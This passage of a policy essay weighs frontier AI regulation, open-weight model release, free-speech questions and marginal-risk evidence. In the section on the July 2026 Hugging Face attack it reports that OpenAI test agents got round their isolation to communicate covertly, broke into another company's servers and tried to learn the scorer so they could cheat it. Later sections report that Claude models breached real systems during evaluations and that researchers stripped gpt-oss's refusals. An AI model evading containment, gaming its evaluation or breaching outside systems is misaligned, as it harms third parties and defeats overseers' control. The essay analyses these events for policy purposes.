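California took much the same approach after the veto of SB 1047. Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes the report's approach as "trust but verify", with transparency, adverse event reporting and thresholds that regulators can adapt. The case for acting early was that some harm might be irreversible, according to Industry Insider's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits*.

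Five of the people who wrote the California report, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had joined Narayanan in a 2024 article to call for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy". The report is consistent with that article, because a duty to publish test results commits a state to very little and helps supply the evidence they wanted. Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the report came out.

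### The attack on Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 are the best available test of the claim that evidence arrives in time. OpenAI was measuring how well its models, with reduced safeguards, could break into software. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes how roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

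Many of the agents had been stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had worked out the right answers days earlier, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them.

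This fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of misalignment, in which a badly behaved system would fail in some low-stakes setting and its makers would then shut it down and redesign it. These agents did fail in a test, but the failure was a break-in at another company, and the shutdown was slow. An OpenAI team saw the message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was, and the tests resumed. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI has conceded that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

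The evidence existed about six weeks before the attack, but it hadn't reached the people who needed it. If the FRONTIER Act had been law, its 72-hour reporting deadline might have given the team in May a reason to escalate the matter. But the deadline would have helped only if someone had recognised a few odd files and internet requests as a loss of control. A rule on containing agents during tests, with an outside check, would have addressed the problem more directly.

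The damage was also limited. The agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data, which falls far short of a catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act defines one. The attack shows that loss of control during testing is no longer a speculative risk, but it provides much less evidence about whether an uncontrolled agent could kill people. It also offers some support for the resilience argument, since Hugging Face used AI, including a Chinese open-weight model, to defend itself.

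Kapoor and Narayanan's May essay describes an "extraordinary" intervention as one that restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens those who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal process of government. A containment law enacted today would respond to harm that has occurred, bind the companies whose agents caused it, and go through Congress. By their test, it would be fairly ordinary regulation. They wrote before the July attack and may see the matter differently.

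### Disclosures and pauses without an order

Opponents of regulation can point out that OpenAI announced its involvement in the attack on 21 July, the day after it linked its agents to the attack (OpenAI, 2026). But Hugging Face had already publicly reported a break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have expected the matter to stay secret.

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence for voluntary action. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's announcement. It found six, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. In one case a model published a malicious software package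 that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents secret.

Anthropic cited OpenAI's disclosure, rather than any legal duty, as its reason for looking. SB 53's incident-reporting rule was already in force and may have covered these events, so the law could also have had an influence. But the earliest break-in dated from April, and Anthropic had a record of it for about three months before OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. Axios reported that Meta also disclosed hacking by its models in the weeks after the attack. Publicity seems to be a large part of why these incidents came to light. If OpenAI had only reported confidentially to the government, as under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic might not have checked. If lawmakers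 want evidence, they should probably require a short public notice as well.

Disclosures also can't show how many companies found something and kept it to themselves. And a company that invites investigators sets the terms of their work. METR's staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their account. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders had affected some of its drafting decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with statutory access would not need to worry about being invited back. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry of this kind could take weeks or months.

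OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, and only for the latest models meant for release, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. This is evidence that a developer will delay its own work for safety without an order from a regulator. It is weaker evidence that developers will do so in time, because the pause came after the break-in.

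A second reason for the pause was Astra, OpenAI's next model. Citing the BBC, tbreak reported that early results suggested Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. A developer that rates its own product this way evidently doesn't regard the danger as speculative. However, the rating measures what the model can do, not how much harm will follow once safeguards are in place.

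OpenAI wrote the scale, ran the assessment and decided what the result meant for release. A law like SB 53, which holds a company to its own plan, would make it harder to abandon such a scheme under commercial pressure. Lawmakers would not have to decide where the critical level lies, which partly eases the worry about lock-in.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In biology the recent evidence favours the sceptics more. AI models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so many people have inferred that the models could help a beginner make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models of the time, without the filters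 that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks the participants attempted tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

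With success rates this low, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models when beginners use them, but not against a smaller one. It did not test trained biologists.

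High scores on written biology tests evidently overstated what beginners could do with the models. This weakens the case for blocking a model's release because of a high score, but not the case for publishing the scores.

The trial's timing is a problem for those who want to wait before legislating. The participants finished in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. No law required the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it. A statute could require developers to pay for a repeat with each new generation of models, but the results would still arrive months after the tests.

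## What safety duties would mean for open-weight release

Developers test a model before releasing it, but other safety duties, such as watching for misuse or switching the model off, continue after release. Developers may be unable to carry out these later duties once they have posted the weights, because they no longer control the copies. Some opponents conclude that binding rules would amount to a ban on open weights, even if no law called it a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to "Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The accusation is fair for only some safety duties.

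| Duty | Can a developer that posts its weights comply? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and model reports | Yes |
| Test before release | Yes, though the tests should cover modified versions |
| Report incidents | Yes, for those it hears about |
| Protect the weights from theft | Only until release |
| Monitor users and block abusers | Only on its own service |
| Patch a fault | It can offer a new version but can't make anyone install it |
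| Shut down or recall the model | Only its own copies |
| Answer for modified versions | Depends on the wording |

Some supporters of open models want testing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that laboratories release open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation, in return for protection from antitrust law. The US government's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Developers don't need that exemption, because they can hand over a model for review before they post it.

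Incident reports are less complete for open models because the developer can't see what users do. This doesn't necessarily put the developer in breach. Under SB 1047, the 72-hour reporting deadline would have started only when a developer learned of an incident or had good reason to believe one had occurred.

Developers have no realistic way to recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that people had downloaded Meta's open model more than a million times.

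A law can also block open release without imposing duties that continue after release. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model with more than a 0.1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. One model has a 1% chance without safeguards and a 0.05% chance with them. Its developer could offer it as a closed service but couldn't post the weights, because users could remove the safeguards and raise the chance back to 1%. The developer of a second model, with a 0.02% chance even without safeguards, could release it either way.

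Such a law would ban open release only for models that are dangerous once someone has removed their safeguards. But nobody can measure that danger so precisely, and a cautious developer might also keep closed a model that the law would allow it to release. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that critics of SB 1047 feared liability would discourage companies like Meta from releasing weights, which would hurt startups that can't afford to train their own models.

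### How SB 1047's shutdown clause changed

The first draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every device in the possession of "a person". The draft did not specify which person, and it defined the word to include any individual or company. Read literally, the clause required a developer to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's computer.

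A developer could avoid the duty by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out a dangerous capability in its model. The developer had to account for changes others might make to the model, which is a hard test for any frontier model to pass.

Legislators then rewrote the clause several times. The 5 June version is the California Legislature's amended *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The next appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The final text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed at the end of August.

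| Version | What a shutdown had to cover | When a modified model stopped being the original developer's concern |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Never, unless someone had trained it independently |
| 5 June | Copies held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, with an exclusion for models under standard licences | After fine-tuning with more than 25% of the original training compute |
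| 18 June | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled | After fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Final | Training, and only those models and derivatives the developer controlled | As above, if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the shutdown clause had caused "constant consternation for the open-source community". The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the June exclusion for standard licences was too hard to interpret. The committee replaced it with a simpler definition that let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that runs a model rather than into the model. It assured people who download models that the models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".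 Its draft still listed "a covered model" without saying whose, so a lawyer could have argued that the definition included downloaded copies. The final text added "controlled by a developer" to rule out that reading.

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who later worked on California's policy report, made the best-known objection. In Fortune (2024), she warned on 6 August that the bill would "stifle our open-source community". She argued, in Carnegie Endowment (2024)'s summary, that developers would be unlikely to build on a model that a full shutdown might disable. This was a fair reading of the February draft but is wrong about the final text, which would have let a startup keep a copy it was running itself. Marcus made much the same reply to Li at the time. By late September, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the scope of the "kill switch"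 among the provisions opponents had misrepresented.

The final bill left one way to switch off someone else's copy of a model. It required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's resources for training or running models if the customer used enough to train a frontier model. A company running a downloaded model on that scale could therefore have lost its rented hardware, but a small startup would have been far below that threshold.

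### Responsibility for modified versions

The shutdown amendments did not settle who would be responsible for what other people did to a model. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, objected that companies have little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it, Bloomberg Law reported. Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Ng thought that liability for other people's misuse would be especially hard on open-source developers.

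The committee's staff had a similar doubt. Their rewrite of the bill left the original developer responsible for a model until someone had fine-tuned it with almost a third as much compute as the threshold for initial training. They wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across that range. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth as much text, begins to change a model's behaviour.

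The committee also closed a loophole unrelated to open weights. Earlier drafts exempted derivative models from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer could have copied its own model to new machines and claimed the exemption. The committee made developers responsible for both models and derivatives, which was sensible for closed models but expanded what an open-weight developer might be held responsible for.

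The final text eased some of that burden. Developers had to protect derivatives from unauthorised access and report incidents affecting them only if they controlled those derivatives. Two heavier duties applied even to derivatives they did not control. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm, and they could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would do so.

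Meta's objection therefore still partly applied after the amendments, but "unrealistic" was an overstatement. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm that the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled. A developer that had tested its model with the safeguards removed and found little danger would have had a good defence. If it had found serious danger, it could not have published the weights, as legislators intended.

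The Carnegie Endowment reported that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, cited the $10 million threshold as a response to the open-source community's concerns. Anyone who spent more than that on fine-tuning, and used enough compute, would have become the responsible developer. But the final definition counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy whose safeguards someone had stripped for $500 might not count. This looks like a drafting mistake. It may not have mattered much, since a developer's tests also had to address what people could do to the original model after release.

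Other objections were too broad for these amendments to satisfy. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for the industry. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open-source software or models, supported the bill's goals but asked for changes to protect open-source work. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley thought the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would still be a significant burden.

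### Europe and the current American rules

The EU's AI Act gives open-source models a partial exemption. A developer that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the class that faces the Act's strictest duties, so it does not help developers of open frontier models. They can carry out most of those duties before release or when they learn of a problem. But a recall order from the European Commission would stop official distribution in Europe without retrieving the copies people already have.

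Wiener's next bill, SB 53, is now in force as California's frontier AI law, and an open-weight developer can meet its main duties. The claim that binding rules amount to a ban on open-weight release is therefore wrong about that law.

The claim has more force against the FRONTIER Act. The act's plans and yearly audits pose no special problem for open models, but a licensed verifier weighing an open model's benefits against its catastrophic risk would have to discount any safeguard that users can remove. An emergency order to suspend deployment could make a developer take down its download page, but it couldn't stop people from using copies already on their own machines, so for open weights the power would be useful mainly before release.

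### Enforcing a ban or a licence

A government could forbid developers to post weights, websites to host them, companies to offer the models as a service, or anyone to run them. Each ban would be harder to enforce than the one before. Few companies can train a frontier model, and a regulator can easily tell whether one of them has published its weights. The big hosting sites and cloud companies are also easy to find. A person with a copy on a private computer is harder to find, and the file may still be available from a server abroad.

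When other companies can host and modify a model, it is unclear what a ban on it would cover. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, a version improved by an American startup, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A statute could answer these questions, but officials would still have to show which model a startup's product came from. The White House reportedly prefers bans on particular Chinese models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

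Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Cloud companies are one plausible chokepoint, and SB 1047 would have used it by placing duties on cluster operators. Controls on cloud companies would catch large commercial users more reliably than a small group with its own hardware.

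A licensing rule would require developers to get an agency's permission before posting weights. The agency could test the model first, but it would have to make the right decision the first time, because revoking the licence later would not recover copies people had already downloaded. The agency would also have no power over a foreign developer that published without permission.

A US export rule of January 2025 required licences for some transfers of advanced models' weights but let developers publish open weights without one. The Commerce Department's reason, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the benefits of allowing this "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left room for the department to require licences for open weights later, but it moved to withdraw the whole rule in May 2025.

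### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

Even an enforceable licence might be unconstitutional in the United States. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment constrains the government's ability to limit the publication and use of open models. The argument has three premises:

1. Computer code can be speech.
2. Publishing weights is publishing code.
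3. A law that requires official permission to publish speech is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional.

The first premise has good support. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. According to Lawfare, the State Department refused permission for both, and a federal district court held that both were speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

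Both cases concerned source code, which people write and read. The second premise is weaker because a model's weights are billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read them as an argument or a set of instructions. People mostly download weights to run them. Defenders can reply that the law protects a song even though nobody reads the digital file that stores it. But that file encodes a particular work that someone composed, and it's much less clear what weights express before anyone prompts the model. Researchers do study weights directly, which may give some releases a better claim to protection than others.

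A court could accept the second premise and still uphold a restriction. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it. The court applied a less demanding test because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it conveyed. A law against publishing weights that help people make weapons could be defended in the same way. *The Open Weight Paradox* therefore goes too far in treating protection for code as settling which test a court would apply.

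The third premise covers fewer rules than opponents sometimes suggest. A duty to test a model before release delays publication but doesn't require an official's approval. SB 1047 would have prohibited unreasonably dangerous releases without requiring developers to get a licence. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would come closer to licensing if officials could reject a model after testing it.

If weights are speech, a licensing law would at least need procedural protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to justify their decisions and give applicants a quick route to a court ruling. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders already come with similar protections. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building them into any licensing regime, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. CDT (2024), a digital-rights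 group, also advised the government that it might need to tailor its policies on open models to the First Amendment.

Two rulings from 2025 are relevant, but neither concerned weights. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the app's sale or shutdown raised a free-speech issue, then upheld it under a less demanding test because the government's national-security reasons did not depend on what users said. That reasoning helps defenders of a security-based ban on releasing weights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. In October 2026, Vagle still described the status of weights as unclear.

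### Whether disclosure rules compel speech

There is a separate free-speech argument against the duty to publish. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, so a company could object to writing a safety plan or a model report. This argument applies equally to open and closed models. Unlike most of the other arguments, it also applies to the lightest binding rules.

Courts often let governments require businesses to disclose information. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court sided with a social media company against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court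 reasoned that these reports went beyond facts about a product because they required companies to take positions on contested subjects.

A frontier developer's test results and incident reports look like facts, but a statement that the remaining catastrophic risk is acceptable looks more like an opinion. A company might persuade a court that the state can't require such a statement. Lawmakers could make that ruling less likely by asking for the tests a company ran, the results and the safeguards in use, and letting readers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

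## Whether open weights raise or lower the risk

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter from many technology companies, argues that open models make people safer. If they do, restricting them would make little sense. The letter, dated 24 July and posted by Microsoft, appeared amid reports that US officials might ban American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models.

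### The July letter and the reply from Anthropic

On safety, the letter argues that outsiders who can examine a model will find its faults and build safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because a closed model can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It also argues that open models increase competition, which should lower prices, and give customers more control, since a company that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data and isn't tied to one supplier. Those last benefits are real, but they don't make misuse less likely.

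The letter's precedent for outside scrutiny is open-source software, where outsiders read the code and submit fixes. Model weights are harder to inspect than code. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agree that some safety research requires access to weights, but note that other research also needs the training data, which developers of open models often keep private. Fixes also help less with models than with software, because someone misusing a model would rather keep the unfixed version.

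The argument about single points of failure is a good one for outages, or for a supplier that withdraws a model its customers depend on. It is weaker for misuse, because open release replaces a few guarded services with many unguarded copies. The letter itself says that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

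Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models, because the people likely to launch an attack are not legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would exempt less capable ones. He conceded that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part.

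Amodei accepted much of what the letter says about access, competition and control. He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that attackers would benefit more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting the population would take years even in the best case.

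The two positions are closer than the dispute suggested, since the letter opposes a ban and Amodei doesn't want one. But the letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while a test before release is meant to find the danger before anyone is harmed. The test would also be harder for open models to pass, since safeguards that users can remove would do little to help them pass it.

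Critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect its business from cheaper competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. That is a reason to check Amodei's claims, most of which tests could settle. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the belief that open models are riskier than equally powerful closed ones. But it argues mainly from flexibility, cost and competition, and doesn't say what should happen when users remove a safeguard.

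### What marginal risk measures

Both sides are really arguing about what open release adds to dangers that exist without it. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk. They define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond the risk from closed models or from older technologies such as web search. It can be written as a subtraction:

*marginal risk = expected harm if the developer posts the weights − expected harm in the comparison case*

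Whether open weights raise or lower the risk depends heavily on what they are compared with. To use invented figures, suppose some kind of cyberattack does $100 million of damage a year with existing tools. The damage would rise to $104 million if a developer offered a new model only as a closed service, and to $110 million if it posted the weights. The marginal risk of posting the weights is then $10 million compared with existing tools, but $6 million compared with closed release. The marginal risk is close to zero if a rival has already posted an equally capable model. If the open model helped defenders enough to cut the damage to $95 million, the marginal risk compared with existing tools would be minus $5 million, which is roughly what the letter's argument about defenders implies.

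Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk. The cyber example below is theirs. They discuss biology only briefly, so the biology column extends their method.

| Step | Cyber: finding flaws in software | Biology: making a known virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states search code for flaws to exploit | Someone with little training tries to follow written instructions |
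| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools and need only one flaw | Much of the written information is already online |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, patches, rewards for reporting flaws | Scarce laboratory skill, screening of ingredients, public health services |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | In 2024, no known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model | In 2024, two studies found no significant gain over the internet in access to information |
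| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Fairly easy, since defenders can run the same tools on their own systems | Hard, if Amodei is right that protection takes years |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Practical skill remains a barrier that a model can't remove |

In 2024, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rated the marginal risk from open models as low for automated searches for software flaws. It rated the risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already been used to harm people and could run on a phone. The paper also checked seven published studies of misuse against its six-step framework for assessing risk and found six of them incomplete. Those six studies may still be correct, but they hadn't shown that open models increased the risk.

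The US government took a similar view in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". It wanted officials to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later. NTIA also admitted that its report offered little insight into future models, and that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after developers had released dangerous models.

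### How rising capability changes the answer

Models have improved a great deal since then, and the fourth step is out of date in both columns.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had open models attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with a leading closed model until about step 11 and then stalled. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, the result differs from the evidence available in 2024, when no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model even at the narrower task of finding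 flaws. The low estimate of marginal risk now depends much more on the assumption that defenders will keep better tools than attackers.

The evidence on biology conflicts. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models first matched its baseline for PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. They also do better than those experts at laboratory troubleshooting, which is closer to the practical skill thought to be the barrier. But the randomised trial with novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, so the marginal risk could still be small. Biology is more worrying than cyber at the fifth step, because defending a city against a biological attack is harder than patching software.

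A series of open releases can also add up to a significant risk even when each adds little to the last. Suppose a regulator limits only marginal risk, allowing any release that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by no more than 0.2 percentage points over the best open model already available. Ten releases that each add 0.15 points would all pass, but together they would raise the chance by 1.5 points. A limit on the total increase would prevent this.

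### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's own researchers, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), gave that warning about successive releases in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the most thorough published test of what an attacker could do with an open model. They studied gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Earlier developers had mostly checked whether the released version of an open model refused dangerous requests, which revealed little about how the model would behave once someone had altered it.

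Wallace and colleagues instead altered the larger gpt-oss model themselves. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They nearly eliminated its refusals of unsafe requests without damaging its other abilities, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline. A regulator who tested only the released version would have learned almost nothing about the danger.

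They compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also fell short of experts at correcting laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model that was already available.

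Training the model on 264 hacking puzzles barely helped. No model, including o3, got through any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code in private could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system probably couldn't.

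According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in biology or cyber, and the company went ahead with the release.

The study could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival open models the same dangerous training, so they probably underestimated what was already available and overstated what gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product. The cyber result is the most out of date. Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 was getting about a third of the way through the British network attack, although the two organisations' simulated networks are not directly comparable.

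Despite these faults, the study shows that a developer can run the kind of test Amodei wants on an open model before posting it. In this case, the result supported open release.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models got all the text, and others got a version from which the researchers had filtered documents that might touch on biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. The whole filtering process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the versions that need less computation are simple.

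The models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on general knowledge but much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge. On the harder version of those questions, they did no better than chance. The filtering held up against the researchers' attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, and often far fewer.

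This is a considerable improvement, but the models could still use dangerous information in text they were given. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore find what its training left out. A second kind of safeguard helped with this, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every attack. They add that if a search tool can find the information, a person could too, so the model may add little.

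Filtering out only some of the relevant text may not work. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text in several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no sign that this hurt the model's performance in biology. It is also unclear how well filtering would work in a far larger model, which might infer some of the missing facts. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can't find flaws in software would probably be a poor programmer.

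Amodei mentions other promising methods for making open models safer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to fund their development by pledging tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of safety and performance. This could reduce the risk without a ban, but it would depend on tests good enough to show which models meet the standards.

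### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models are still the most capable, and the size of their lead affects how much a new open release adds. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute measured the lead on cyber tasks by finding older closed models that performed about as well as two leading open ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and its simulated networks.

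Epoch AI, a research organisation, made a more general estimate of how far open models lag, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates. Its *Open-weight models* page also gives a figure for a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

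| Test | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model 7 months older |
| Epoch's general index | 4 months on average |
| The same index, if the open model must actually score higher | 6 months |
| Furniture assembly | About 7 months |

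The institute summarises its cyber results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the network attack was longer, as the table shows, but the institute treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

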